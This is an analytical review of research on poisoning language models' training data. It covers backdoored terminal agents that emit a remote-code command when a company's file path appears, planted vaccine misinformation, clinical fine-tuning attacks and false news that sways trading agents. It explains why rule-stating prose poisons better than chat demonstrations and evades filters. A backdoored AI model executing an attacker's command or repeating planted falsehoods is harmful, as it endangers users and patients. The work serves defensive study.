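The researchers trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, using the design of Qwen3, an open model family from Alibaba. They trained each model on the same 100 billion tokens, mostly from FineWeb. That gave the largest model 25 tokens per parameter and the smallest 167, so all three reached at least the Chinchilla-optimal ratio, unlike Zhang and colleagues' 7B model. In the main experiments, 0.1 per cent of the tokens were poison, and the researchers repeated each run with three random seeds.

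Post-training used only clean data and had three steps:

- Supervised fine-tuning made five passes over about 144,000 examples, a little under half of them about terminal commands.
- Preference training used 9,369 pairs of safer and less safe answers.
- Reinforcement learning used 200 tasks with an automatic check on the model's command.

The result was a very simple agent that turns a request into a terminal command. During reinforcement learning it had one turn per task, whereas a commercial coding agent may read files, run a command, look at the output and continue for many steps. All the post-training of the 4B model took about 17 hours, compared with four and a half days of pretraining on more processors.

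To test the attack, the researchers wrote about 1,000 new prompts for each trigger and ran each prompt 32 times. They counted a prompt as a success if the command appeared in at least one of the outputs, and did not execute the commands. They also had a language model check a sample of the outputs, and it classified well over 90 per cent of the commands as ones that would have worked in a real terminal.

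### Stating a rule instead of demonstrating it

Zhang and colleagues had written their poison as chats in which the assistant does what the attacker wants. Hu and colleagues adapted this to agents with transcripts in which a user's message contains the trigger and the assistant replies with the attacker's command. They used 32 public chat layouts but left out the one their own agent would use, because an outsider could not know it.

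The researchers compared these transcripts with ordinary technical prose that states the connection between the trigger and the command as a fact. The prose documents contain no assistant, and nobody in them carries out the command. The model has to learn the rule from a description of it, then apply it in a chat format that does not appear in those documents.

Stating the rule worked much better than demonstrating it. With the natural trigger, the final 4B agent produced the command for 92.7 per cent of prompts after training on stated rules and 3.2 per cent after training on demonstrations. With the rare trigger, the figures were 10.5 per cent and zero.

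Hu and colleagues suggest that demonstrations teach a habit of replying in a certain way, which clean conversations can overwrite, while statements teach something closer to a belief. Clean post-training shows the agent how to use a terminal but never contradicts the belief. Some earlier work makes this plausible. *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, a preliminary report by Hu, Wright and colleagues from a different team at Anthropic, found that training on documents that only discuss a model's tendency to exploit flaws in its scoring can change how often it does so. *Believe It or Not*, by Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), found that fine-tuning a model on synthetic documents often, but not always, produces genuine belief in the facts they plant.

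The agent experiment does not test this explanation directly, and there are simpler ones. The statements were written in 50 styles and the demonstrations in 20, so the model saw the stated rule in more varied contexts. The demonstrations also linked the command to chat layouts that the agent never saw again. It is too early to conclude that prose always works better for poisoning. In the comment-section study, chat labels seemed to help a bias towards one company persist through fine-tuning, though the effect was small, and the chat format worked well for Zhang and colleagues' gibberish backdoor.

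For a developer, the result is still bad news, because a filter that looks for chat transcripts would miss the more effective documents.

### Success in 32 attempts and in one

The table gives the results for stated rules at a poisoning rate of 0.1 per cent, after all post-training. Each figure is the average of three runs, with the lowest and highest in brackets.

| Model | Natural trigger, any of 32 attempts | Natural trigger, single attempt | Rare trigger, any of 32 attempts | Rare trigger, single attempt |
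|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 13.1% (0.5 to 30.6) | 0.7% | 2.1% (0.0 to 3.6) | 0.1% |
| 1.7B | 51.9% (24.4 to 83.5) | 10.9% | 4.0% (0.3 to 9.4) | 0.4% |
| 4B | 92.7% (87.9 to 96.7) | 50.9% | 10.5% (3.8 to 20.0) | 1.8% |

The single-attempt figures better indicate what happens when an agent encounters the trigger once. In a single attempt, the strongest attack worked about half the time and the rare trigger worked about one time in 55. A low rate can still be dangerous if the attacker can reach many users. If the rare trigger appeared 1,000 times, the agent would write the command about 18 times on average.

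The attempts were far from independent. In the most successful 4B run with the rare trigger, 4.0 per cent of single attempts worked. If every attempt at every prompt had that chance, 32 attempts would succeed for about 73 per cent of prompts:

$$1 - (1 - 0.0396)^{32} \approx 0.73$$

The command appeared at least once in 32 attempts for 20 per cent of the prompts, and for those prompts it appeared in about one attempt in five. The backdoor therefore depended heavily on the wording of the request or the material around it. An attacker would gain more from reaching many different requests than from having an agent repeat the same one.

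Larger models were more vulnerable with both triggers. All three sizes trained on the same corpus with the same amount of poison, so extra clean text cannot have affected the comparison. But results varied widely between runs. With the natural trigger, the attack succeeded more often in the most vulnerable 0.6B run than in the least vulnerable 1.7B run, and its success rate ranged from 24.4 to 83.5 per cent across the three 1.7B runs, which differed only in their seed.

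Hu and colleagues expect commercial models to be at least as vulnerable, since the success rate was still climbing at 4 billion parameters, although this is a long extrapolation. Commercial models are far larger, but they also train on much more text per parameter, and many go through an intermediate training stage on selected data, which this experiment left out. The researchers acknowledge that nobody knows how that stage would affect the poison.

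### The natural trigger and its missing control

The natural trigger was a file path in the user's own request that contained a particular company's name. The researchers used only invented paths. After supervised fine-tuning, the agent responded 92.2 per cent of the time to paths from the poisoned documents and 92.0 per cent of the time to paths that did not appear in its training data.

Three control tests show that the poison caused the behaviour:

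- Clean models, trained without poison, never produced the command, even on prompts with a trigger.
- After post-training, the poisoned models never produced it on 300 ordinary terminal tasks.
- On the rare-trigger tasks with the trigger removed or replaced by a harmless identifier, the poisoned models produced it in at most 0.06 per cent of attempts.

The third test has no counterpart for the natural trigger, which leaves a gap because the two triggers were tested with different kinds of requests. Prompts with the rare trigger were for routine jobs such as checking files or processes, and the researchers excluded any request to download or install something because it might set off the behaviour by itself. Prompts with the natural trigger were requests to set up a system. In one example in the paper, the user explicitly asks for a remote setup script, so a command that fetches and runs remote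 code is close to what the user wanted.

Some of the 92.7 per cent may therefore be due to the kind of request rather than the company's name. The clean models scored zero, so the poisoning caused the behaviour, but this doesn't show that the poisoned agent needed the path. Old and new paths gave matching results, which would be expected whether the agent had learned to recognise the company's name or mostly reacted to setup requests. Running the same requests with another company's name would have distinguished between these explanations.

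Hu and colleagues present the natural trigger as the more dangerous, and it may well be, since the attacker doesn't have to deliver it. But the gap between 92.7 and 10.5 per cent may partly reflect the tasks, because the natural trigger was tested in a favourable task and the rare string in an unrelated one. An attacker who hid the rare string in a setup request might do better than 10.5 per cent. If setup requests alone could set off the behaviour, the backdoor would affect more users but be easier for a tester to find.

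Capability scores were no more useful for detecting the poisoning after post-training than after pretraining. The researchers compared each model's answers with reference commands for the 300 ordinary tasks. The poisoned 4B agents chose the right first word 67.2 per cent of the time, and the clean agent 64.6 per cent. The poisoned agents matched the whole command exactly in 11.5 per cent of cases, and the clean agent in 11.9 per cent. These were not strong agents, although a command can be correct without matching the reference exactly.

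### What post-training did to the backdoor

Before post-training, the 4B models with the natural trigger produced the command for 30.2 per cent of prompts on average, but the three runs varied widely, with one at 85 per cent and another at 1.3. The average rose to 92.0 per cent after supervised fine-tuning, and was 91.3 after preference training and 92.7 after reinforcement learning, even though the post-training was clean. Hu and colleagues attribute the rise to the chat layout of the test prompts. The base model had not yet learned this layout, they argue, so it could not show what it had learned from the poison.

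The low starting figure makes it impossible to tell how much of the backdoor was removed by fine-tuning, though much of it remained. It is also impossible to tell whether larger models kept the backdoor better through post-training, as the researchers suggest, or learned it better in the first place.

Of the later steps, preference training changed almost nothing, unsurprisingly, because its examples were about safe conversation. Reinforcement learning reduced the success of the rare trigger at every size, from 13.8 to 10.5 per cent in the 4B model, from 6.9 to 4.0 in the 1.7B and from 3.9 to 2.1 in the 0.6B. These differences are small compared with the variation between runs, but a drop of a quarter to nearly a half is notable after training on only 200 tasks. A company's much longer reinforcement learning might reduce the trigger's success further. The 4B model showed no such decline with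 the natural trigger.

The German backdoor that Souly and colleagues planted in Pythia did not last as well. It almost disappeared during simulated alignment, which directly opposed the planted behaviour. Hu and colleagues still cite that study as evidence of persistence.

The agents' post-training did not target the trigger or commands that run remote code, which is closer to a real developer's situation. But a developer who trained agents to avoid such commands, or blocked the commands from running, might get a very different result.

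### How many documents an action needs

The main experiments used far more than a few hundred documents. In the runs with less poison, 2,500 documents made up 0.0005 per cent of 100 billion tokens, or about 200 tokens each. At the same length, 0.1 per cent comes to

$$\frac{0.001 \times 100{,}000{,}000{,}000}{200} = 500{,}000 \text{ documents}$$

The researchers generated the text using 20 technical fields, 500 topics in each and 50 writing styles, which also gives 500,000 (20 × 500 × 50).

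They tried smaller numbers in single runs, all with stated rules. The table shows the percentage of prompts for which the command appeared in at least one of 32 attempts after all post-training. The last column comes from the main experiments, where 92.7 is the average of three runs and 20.0 is a single run. A dash means they reported no run with that combination.

| Model and corpus | Trigger | 250 documents | 2,500 | 50,000 | About 500,000 |
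|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, 15 billion tokens | Rare | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.6 | – |
| 1.7B, 40 billion tokens | Rare | 0.0 | – | 20.8 | – |
| 4B, 100 billion tokens | Rare | – | 1.4 | 0.8 | 20.0 |
| 0.6B, 15 billion tokens | Natural | 0.0 | 0.0 | – | – |
| 1.7B, 40 billion tokens | Natural | 0.0 | 0.0 | – | – |
| 4B, 100 billion tokens | Natural | 0.0 | – | – | 92.7 |

The attack failed in all five runs with 250 documents, including the run with the 4B model and the natural trigger, a combination that reached 92.7 per cent with 500,000 documents. With 2,500 documents, the best result was 1.4 per cent of prompts (14 of 1,000), or 0.07 per cent of single attempts. This result is unlikely to be a fluke of the test, because the same model never produced the command without the trigger, and a second test with the trigger elsewhere in the prompt gave 1.7 per cent. But it comes from one run, and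 the same model scored only 0.3 per cent before reinforcement learning.

The runs with 50,000 poisoned documents are hard to interpret. The 1.7B model reached 20.8 per cent, while the smaller and larger models stayed below 1 per cent. The three 1.7B models trained on ten times as many poisoned documents reached at most 9.4 per cent. The corpus with 50,000 poisoned documents was smaller than theirs, but the poison was also a smaller share of it. Chance differences between runs can evidently outweigh a tenfold change in the amount of poison, so the table does not give a reliable minimum number of poisoned documents. For the natural trigger in the 4B model, the minimum could be anywhere between 250 and 500,000, because the researchers tested nothing in between.

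Souly and colleagues' 250 documents were about eight times as long as the agent documents, so the counts are not directly comparable. 250 agent documents contain 50,000 tokens, compared with 420,000 in the gibberish experiment. A fairer comparison is with 2,500 agent documents, which contain 500,000 tokens and ten times as many mentions of the trigger. By either measure, those agents had at least as much poison as the models that learned to write gibberish, but the attack barely worked. Teaching an agent a specific command that lasts through post-training seems to take much more poison than teaching a base model to produce random text.

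The planted command was also always the same. Hu and colleagues note that they have not shown the same durability for behaviour that adapts to its surroundings, such as a coding agent's inserting a different subtle flaw into each program. Such behaviour would presumably be harder to learn from a small number of documents.

None of this refutes Souly and colleagues' main finding that the number of malicious documents needed hardly changes as clean text is added. The number needed to make an agent act could be high and still be fixed. Hu and colleagues did not run the experiment needed to find out, which would keep the model and the number of malicious documents the same, enlarge the corpus and repeat each run several times. The rarity of the trigger gives some reason to expect a fixed number, but less for a company's file paths, because a bigger crawl would include more genuine documents that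 mention them alongside harmless commands.

The number of posts an attacker would need depends on whether the attack takes a fixed number of documents or a fixed share of the corpus. If 500,000 documents are enough whatever the size of the corpus, they would be about 0.0017 per cent of Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion tokens. If the attack needs 0.1 per cent, it would take about 30 million documents. At the 4 per cent survival rate for text in comment sections, the attacker would need roughly 13 million posts in the first case and 750 million in the second. Even 13 million is about 2,000 times the 6,300 posts that would get 250 documents into a corpus.

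## Medical advice: the experiment with planted health misinformation

If enough false claims about a vaccine get into a model's training data, anyone who asks about that vaccine may get a harmful answer, even without a trigger or an agent that can run commands. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Alber et al., 2025) tested this by pretraining models on text that included fake medical articles, and found that harmful output rose even when the articles made up only 0.001 per cent of the training tokens.

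### Where a model's medical text comes from

The researchers used The Pile, a public corpus made up of 22 smaller datasets. They picked 20 topics in each of three fields (general medicine, neurosurgery and medications) and counted how often each dataset mentioned them. TechSpot, a technology news site, reports a total of more than 14 million mentions, in about 4.5 per cent of the documents.

They then sorted the datasets by how well people check what goes into them. They classed fifteen as "stable", including research papers, court opinions and patents. They classed the other seven, including Common Crawl, GitHub and YouTube subtitles, as "vulnerable" because users can add text with little or no review. Most of the medical mentions came from two stable biomedical research datasets run by the US National Library of Medicine, but Common Crawl also supplied a significant share.

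The sorting of sources into stable and vulnerable is rough. Alber and colleagues counted Wikipedia as stable, although they acknowledge that a well-timed edit could still get into a snapshot. A corpus built today would probably be more vulnerable than The Pile, because Common Crawl supplies nearly all the documents in the newer open corpora.

Common conditions such as depression and stroke had the most mentions, and specific medicines had some of the fewest. Planting a false claim about a rarely mentioned medicine would probably take fewer articles, because there would be fewer accurate texts to outweigh.

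### Training on fake articles

GPT-3.5-turbo wrote the fake articles, despite safeguards that should have stopped it. The articles read like research papers but gave advice that contradicted accepted practice. For each field, the researchers generated 50,000 articles, 5,000 on each of ten topics, and kept the field's other ten topics as controls. Generating 50,000 articles, averaging 600 tokens each, cost less than $100.

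The researchers first trained seven models with 1.3 billion parameters, each on 31.4 billion tokens. One model had clean data. For each of the other six, fake articles from a single field replaced 0.5 per cent (157 million) or 1 per cent (314 million) of the training tokens. TechSpot describes these rates as shares of the text about each topic, but according to the paper's supplement they are shares of all the text. Since 50,000 articles contain only about 30 million tokens, each poisoned model must have trained on each of its fake articles about five or ten times.

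None of the models had learned to answer questions, so the researchers tested them by supplying the opening words of a statement, for instance about a topic's treatment or risks, and letting the model continue. They read hundreds of continuations and judged which could harm a patient. TechSpot reports that the poisoned models produced more harmful text about the targeted topics and other medical subjects.

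The effect on other subjects may mean that the models learned a general habit of making confident false claims in the style of a research paper. It could also come from training on so much machine-written medical prose, which would be less worrying. The comparison cannot separate these explanations because the clean model trained on ordinary text in place of the fake articles. A control model trained on accurate articles written by GPT-3.5-turbo would have separated them.

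Further experiments poisoned a single subject, vaccines, at lower rates. They included models with 4 billion parameters, trained on 104.7 billion tokens. The lowest rate that produced a statistically significant rise in harmful text was 0.001 per cent of the training tokens, or about one million. Reaching that rate took 2,000 articles, which cost $5 to generate.

The poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on five standard medical tests, including questions from medical licensing exams. This is weaker evidence that the poisoning is hard to detect than it looks, because models this small, without post-training, probably score close to chance on such questions, and poisoning can't lower those scores much. Still, the tests cover medical knowledge in general, so even a capable model could pass them while repeating a few false claims about vaccines.

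Some accounts exaggerate the experiment. Tangermann, in *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI's Training Data Is Misinformation*, writes that the whole model "falls apart", which is hard to reconcile with the unchanged test scores he reports later. NYU Langone, the hospital system where the senior researcher Eric Oermann works, says the team injected misinformation into popular models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2, but the team poisoned only small models that it had trained itself.

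### Percentage points or a percentage

Tangermann quotes the researchers as writing that the 2,000 articles "led to a 4.8 percent increase in harmful content". This could mean 4.8 more harmful passages in every hundred, or a relative increase of 4.8 per cent in the rate, for example from 10 per cent to 10.48 per cent, which would be a tiny effect.

The number of passages helps to decide between these readings. Suppose the clean model's rate of harmful passages is $p_0$ and the poisoned model's is $p_1$. For the difference to count as statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level, in a one-sided test, each model must produce roughly

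$$n = \frac{1.645^2\,\left[p_0(1-p_0) + p_1(1-p_1)\right]}{(p_1-p_0)^2}$$

passages. If the clean rate were 10 per cent, a rise of 4.8 percentage points would need about 250 passages from each model, while a rise to 10.48 per cent would need about 21,600. Alber and colleagues reviewed hundreds of passages by hand, so the 4.8 almost certainly means percentage points. A different clean rate doesn't change this much, because a rise of 4.8 points never needs more than about 600 passages.

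The poison therefore added roughly one harmful passage in every 21. TechSpot also reports that over 7 per cent of answers contained incorrect information at the 0.001 per cent rate. The two figures may come from different models, so subtracting 4.8 from 7 may not give the clean model's rate.

The test prompts may also differ from the questions people ask a chatbot. Half of the ten opening phrases in the vaccine experiments mentioned risks, dangers, side effects or safety. A parent who asks which vaccines a child needs might get harmful answers less often than this test suggests, or might get the same false claims in a different form.

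### Why 2,000 articles and 250 documents are different measurements

Planting false advice about vaccines took eight times as many documents as planting the gibberish backdoor in Souly and colleagues' study, but only about 2.4 times as much poisoned text (1 million tokens against 420,000), because the medical articles were shorter, at about 500 tokens each.

More importantly, the numbers answer different questions. Souly and colleagues fixed the number of documents and enlarged the corpus. Alber and colleagues chose a share of the corpus, and the 2,000 articles followed from it:

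$$\frac{0.00001 \times 100{,}000{,}000{,}000}{500} = 2{,}000$$

The medical researchers did not test whether 2,000 articles would still work among a trillion training tokens. The threshold for success was also different. The 250 documents made the model reliably show a behaviour when the trigger appeared, whereas the 2,000 articles made harmful text slightly more common. With a larger sample of passages, even less poison might have produced a statistically significant result.

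The researchers estimated what a larger attack would take, assuming that its success depends on the poisoned share of the training data. According to TechSpot, they estimated that attacking Llama 2, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles and cost less than $100. If success depended only on the number of poisoned articles, 2,000 would be enough. For vaccines, a fixed share is the more plausible assumption, because a bigger crawl also brings in more accurate text about them.

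Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026) take the opposite view in their review, *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, which states that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can compromise health care AI whatever the size of the dataset. This claim is based partly on security research about backdoors with rare triggers, so it may not apply to misinformation about vaccines.

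Writing the articles costs less than getting them into the corpus. At the survival rates that Zhang, Jiang and colleagues measured for faulty web text, an attacker would need crawlers to collect between about 3,900 and 2 million articles for 2,000 to reach the corpus.

### Fixes that failed

Alber and colleagues tried three ordinary ways of repairing the 4-billion-parameter models. They put an instruction to follow the best medical evidence before each prompt, gave the model a relevant abstract from a collection of 23 million, and fine-tuned a model on about 16,000 medical questions and answers, ten times over. None of these significantly reduced the rate of harmful passages.

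This is weak evidence that such fixes fail in a real product. The models had no instruction training, so they had never learned to follow instructions or rely on a document in the prompt. The researchers acknowledge that the results might differ for instruction-trained models. The retrieval test was also limited, because the search returned only nine different abstracts for all the prompts.

Sample size is also a problem. The researchers tested the instruction and the retrieved abstracts on the model with 0.001 per cent poison, where the whole effect of the poisoning was 4.8 points. If either fix had removed half of that effect, they would have needed about 1,100 passages per model to detect the change, again assuming a clean rate of 10 per cent. With a few hundred, they could easily have missed a useful improvement.

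The fine-tuning test used a model with a hundred times as much poison, so there was probably more harm to reduce. Fine-tuning failed here, but in the comment-section experiment, Graf and colleagues found that fine-tuning on clean data removed most of a bias towards one company. The two studies used different poison, fine-tuning data and tests, so it is hard to say why their results differ. But developers should not assume that a modest amount of fine-tuning on accurate medical data will correct medical misinformation that a model has learned.

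### Checking answers against a knowledge graph

The researchers had more success checking the model's output with a knowledge graph, a database of facts stored as two concepts and the relationship between them, such as a medicine that "may treat" a disease. Their graph, BIOS, came from an automated search of biomedical papers. After they removed synonyms, it contained 21,706 concepts and 416,302 facts.

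The check works in four steps:

1. GPT-4 reads the model's answer and rewrites each medical claim in the same three-part form.
2. A small language model that specialises in medical searches matches the concepts and the relationship to the closest entries in the graph, so that "lung cancer" can match "lung carcinoma".
3. The program looks for the resulting fact in the graph and treats the claim as false if the fact is missing.
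4. If the original claim contained a negative, the program reverses the verdict.

The last step is needed because the graph mostly lists what is true. For example, it is correct that aspirin does not treat haemorrhagic stroke, which is caused by bleeding. The matching step turns this statement into "aspirin may treat haemorrhagic stroke", which counts as false because it is not in the graph. Reversing that verdict correctly marks the original statement as true.

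On whole passages, the check had a recall of 91.9 per cent, meaning that it caught that share of the harmful ones. Its precision, the share of flagged passages that really were harmful, was 80.3 per cent. Precision also appears as 81.3 per cent in accounts of the study, but only the lower figure agrees with the published F1 score, which combines the two measures:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.803 \times 0.919}{0.803 + 0.919} \approx 0.857$$

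These figures make the check look better than it would be in use, because precision depends on how common harmful passages are. The supplement also gives the accuracy, 78.1 per cent, which makes it possible to work out the mix of passages in the test. With precision $P$, recall $R$ and accuracy $A$, the harmful share $h$ is

$$h = \frac{1-A}{(1-R) + R\,\frac{1-P}{P}} = \frac{0.219}{0.081 + 0.225} \approx 0.71$$

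About 71 per cent of the test passages were harmful and about 29 per cent were harmless. The check wrongly flagged harmless passages amounting to 16 per cent of the whole set, or around 56 per cent of the harmless passages. The table applies these rates to 1,000 answers with different numbers of harmful ones.

| Harmful answers in 1,000 | Caught | Missed | Harmless answers flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
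|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 1 | 559 | 2% |
| 50 | 46 | 4 | 536 | 8% |
| 100 | 92 | 8 | 508 | 15% |
| 715 (as in the test) | 657 | 58 | 161 | 80% |

If 5 per cent of a chatbot's medical answers were harmful, the check would flag 582 of every 1,000 answers, and 536 of those flags would be false alarms. A hospital could not send more than half of all answers to a doctor for review, and users would soon ignore a warning that appeared so often. Better extraction of the claims might greatly reduce the false alarms. The same calculation with the supplement's results for manual extraction gives a false-alarm rate of about 22 per cent, although the mix of passages was different.

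Some of the program's errors come from its design. It counts a true claim as false if the claim is too new or too specific for the graph. It can accept a false denial, because it counts "this medicine does not treat that disease" as true whenever the graph lacks the treatment. A three-part fact also leaves little room for doses. The program might find a painkiller and the complaint it treats in the graph, and approve an answer that recommends twice the safe daily amount.

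NYU Langone says hospitals could easily run the check on consumer-grade hardware. That may be true of the graph and the matching model, but the version that produced these results first sent every passage to GPT-4.

### Poisoning a model for breast-cancer care

Hospitals may prefer to adapt a small open model to their own records, which gives an attacker other ways to attack it. Das, Tariq and colleagues studied BioGPT, a model trained on biomedical text, in *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks* (2024). They fine-tuned a copy on 65,000 anonymised notes about breast-cancer patients at the Mayo Clinic, and attacked both the original and the fine-tuned copy.

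Both attacks were designed to insert the name of an unsuitable medicine into otherwise normal answers. In one example, the model recommends mesna for pain instead of Tylenol. Mesna protects the bladder during some kinds of chemotherapy and is not a painkiller. One attack fine-tuned the model on poisoned questions and answers, and the other edited the model's weights directly to replace one association with another.

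The fine-tuning attack worked better than editing the weights, which produced less coherent text. The fine-tuned model mentioned the planted medicine much more often than a clean model did, and its answers scored about the same on automatic measures of fluency and coherence. The researchers call the medicine's name a "trigger word", but it is the word the attacker wants in the output, so it is not a backdoor trigger in the usual sense.

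Das and colleagues changed the fine-tuning data or the weights, which a stranger cannot normally reach. Their experiments therefore don't show that an attacker could achieve the same result by publishing documents on the web, as they conclude. The same limitation applies to the poisoned fine-tuning in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* and to *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* (2024), in which Han, Nebelung and colleagues planted false medical facts by altering about 1 per cent of a model's weights.

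### False facts in newer models

The vaccine experiment used models that were small even for their time. Tian and Rizoiu (2026) ran a partial test on newer models in *Misinformation Without Triggers*. They continued training eight finished open models, with 0.5 to 48 billion parameters, on text that included 1,000 false statements about each chosen fact, mostly a country's capital. For comparison, they trained matching models on text with true statements in the same positions.

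The models learned the false facts easily and, when asked directly, preferred the false capital to the true one in 95.8 to 100 per cent of cases. To test whether the models would also act on the false fact, the researchers built a game in which a simple program has to pick the right capital from eight cards, using only the model's yes-or-no answers to seven questions. With these models, the program picked the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than with the truthfully trained models.

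A model could also prefer the true answer when asked directly but choose the false one in a game. One model, tested with half as many false statements, still preferred the true capital for some of the facts when asked directly, but those facts accounted for 12 of the 18 games in which its choice moved from the true capital to the false one. Training on corrections restored the right answers to direct questions but did not fully repair the decisions.

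If medical knowledge works the same way, a hospital could ask a model whether a medicine is safe in pregnancy, get the right answer, and still receive a treatment plan affected by the false claim. This is a guess, because choosing among capital cities is much simpler than planning a treatment.

One of their experiments planted false statements about the spleen. The poisoned model's score on a broad set of exam questions fell by 8.0 points, with large losses in medical subjects. But the score of a control model trained on true statements fell by 7.8 points, so almost all of the damage came from the extra training. Without that control, the drop would have looked like an effect of the false statements, and the vaccine study has no such control.

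Tian and Rizoiu added their false statements after pretraining, in a body of text far smaller than a full pretraining corpus. Their results make it unlikely that newer models are immune to false facts, but they don't show that 2,000 articles on the web could plant a false fact in a model.

### From a false answer to a harmed patient

A harmful passage does not injure anyone by itself. Someone has to ask the question, believe the answer and act on it, and nobody else must catch the mistake in time. The expected number of people harmed is roughly

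$$N \times \Delta \times a \times (1-c)$$

where $N$ is the number of relevant questions, $\Delta$ the increase in the rate of harmful answers, $a$ the chance that a person acts on such an answer and $c$ the chance that someone stops them first. The vaccine study measured only $\Delta$, and it did so in models without post-training. A chatbot's $\Delta$ could be much smaller. With a million questions, however, even a rise of 0.1 percentage points would mean 1,000 additional harmful answers.

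People may find these answers convincing. The review *Generative AI and health misinformation* notes that language models often support a false claim with causes and scientific-sounding reasons, which make it more plausible and easier to remember. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues also saw one of their poisoned models support a false comparison with made-up figures.

For patients under medical care, the main protection is a clinician who reads the model's output. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (Artsi, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial in which 50 doctors diagnosed cases with or without a language model. The model scored about 90 per cent by itself, but the doctors who used it were not significantly more accurate than those who didn't. They also tended to consider a narrower list of possible diagnoses, which made the reviewers worry about over-reliance.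 Doctors evidently don't copy everything a model suggests, but if they can overlook its correct suggestions, they probably wouldn't reliably notice the wrong ones.

Some clinicians are already cautious about medical AI tools. Babatunde Carew, commenting on the vaccine study for other clinicians, writes that he uses them to supplement traditional reference works and remains critical of their answers. A doctor with that habit would catch many planted errors. But Han and colleagues point out that people in a busy clinic may not have time to look for subtle differences between an answer and the official guidelines.

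Ordinary mistakes also make planted ones harder to detect. In another study that Artsi and colleagues describe, GPT-4 wrote discharge summaries for 100 emergency-department visits. Only a third of the summaries were free of errors, and 42 per cent contained invented details. Newer models presumably do better, but as long as unpoisoned models make some medical mistakes, a hospital that finds a wrong recommendation has little reason to suspect an attack. Abtahi and colleagues estimate that discovering poisoned health data would commonly take 6 to 12 months, though they base this on hypothetical scenarios rather than real incidents.

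Someone who asks a chatbot at home may have no clinician to check the answer. Retrieval is probably the best protection in that case, since a system that bases its answer on current medical guidelines relies less on its pretraining. The failed retrieval test in the vaccine study is only weak evidence against this, because modern chatbots are trained to use the documents they receive. The quality of those documents still matters, and TechSpot notes that even curated medical databases contain outdated treatments.

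An attacker can also exploit retrieval by hiding instructions in a web page or clinical note, which is quicker than poisoning a corpus. According to *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, these hidden instructions are often a more pressing risk for tools that use retrieval than poisoned training data.

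## Financial markets: from a poisoned model to a moved price

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that poisons a language model's pretraining text to influence trading. The published attacks on trading systems use false news, instructions inserted into the model's input, altered price data, or altered labels in a small training set. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) sorts attacks on financial AI into seventeen kinds. Under data poisoning, it covers altered labels, features and training examples, but no attack on pretraining text. That such an attack could move a share price is therefore an inference from experiments that each test a different step in the process.

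The attack would have to succeed at every stage of a chain:

1. The planted text gets into the corpus.
2. Its effect lasts through post-training.
3. Something ordinary, such as a company's name, sets it off.
4. It changes an analysis or a trade.
5. The same thing happens at enough firms, closely enough in time, to move the price.

### A company's name as the trigger

The first stage looks feasible, at least for public corpora, because a lot of text from comment sections survives their filters. The second stage is doubtful for opinions about companies, since clean fine-tuning left a bias of only 2.6 percentage points in Graf and colleagues' largest model.

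Researchers have used commercial names as triggers since at least 2020, when *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models* made a model write negative sentences after the words "Apple iPhone". The attack required adding at least 50 poisoned examples to the fine-tuning data. Hu and colleagues later poisoned pretraining data, using file paths that contained a company's name as triggers.

*Spinning Sequence-to-Sequence Models with Meta-Backdoors* (2021) argued that poisoning is less feasible when the name is new or rare, because the attacker has to write a large amount of varied text by hand. Language models have largely removed that obstacle because they can generate the text cheaply, as they did for the articles in the vaccine study.

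An obscure company with little written about it may now be the easier target. Its shares probably also trade thinly, so fairly small orders could move the price. But thin trading also limits how much an attacker could earn, and few investors will ask a model about such a company.

### Whether a model's memory changes its trades

A trading system gives its model fresh prices and news, which could easily outweigh what the model learned in pretraining. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) cites research in which models abandoned what they had learned when their input contained contrary evidence that merely looked coherent.

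However, a different experiment by the same researchers shows that what a model remembers can change how it trades. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) gave language models a false tweet that hackers had posted from the Associated Press's account in April 2013, reporting explosions at the White House and an injury to Barack Obama. With the original wording, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash sold its shares in 28 per cent of decisions, and most of its other replies named the 2013 hack or called the item a hoax. When the researchers changed "Barack Obama" to "the President", it sold in 96 per cent of decisions.

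A single name had apparently led the model to recall a famous event from its training data, and this changed the trade. The memory was accurate and made the model trade more cautiously. Planted text about an ordinary company would have to leave an equally strong memory to do comparable harm.

*The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training* (2026) compares "named" and "blind" runs of trading agents around earnings and bad news. As its title indicates, it also attributes an effect to memory. Like the hoax experiment, it concerns what models happened to learn from ordinary data, so it does not show how much an attacker could add.

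### Trading agents that read false news

Most of the direct evidence about trading comes from attacks on the text a model reads while in use. In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, Wang and Saxena built a simple agent around GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, that read price data and news about one of 15 American stocks and decided whether to buy, sell or hold. The researchers added one invented news item and counted a success if it changed the agent's order. In 150 control runs without the invented item, the order never changed, so random variation cannot explain the successes.

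False information changed 62 per cent of the agent's decisions, compared with only 14 per cent for instructions meant to override its rules. Two short reports, one about a chief executive's arrest and one about a finance chief admitting to inflating revenue, worked on all 15 shares in every run. In a separate set of tests based on typical market events, 87 per cent of successful attacks changed the order in the direction the attacker intended.

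Removing either the named source or the signs of urgency from the arrest report cut its success rate from 100 per cent to zero. The comparison used one company's shares and only five runs per version, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

Larger models resisted some attacks but not all. The table gives success rates for five of the strongest attacks on five shares. The average covers two invented facts and three other kinds of false information.

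| Model | Invented facts | Average of the five attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 93% | 44% |
| GPT-5 | 43% | 45% |

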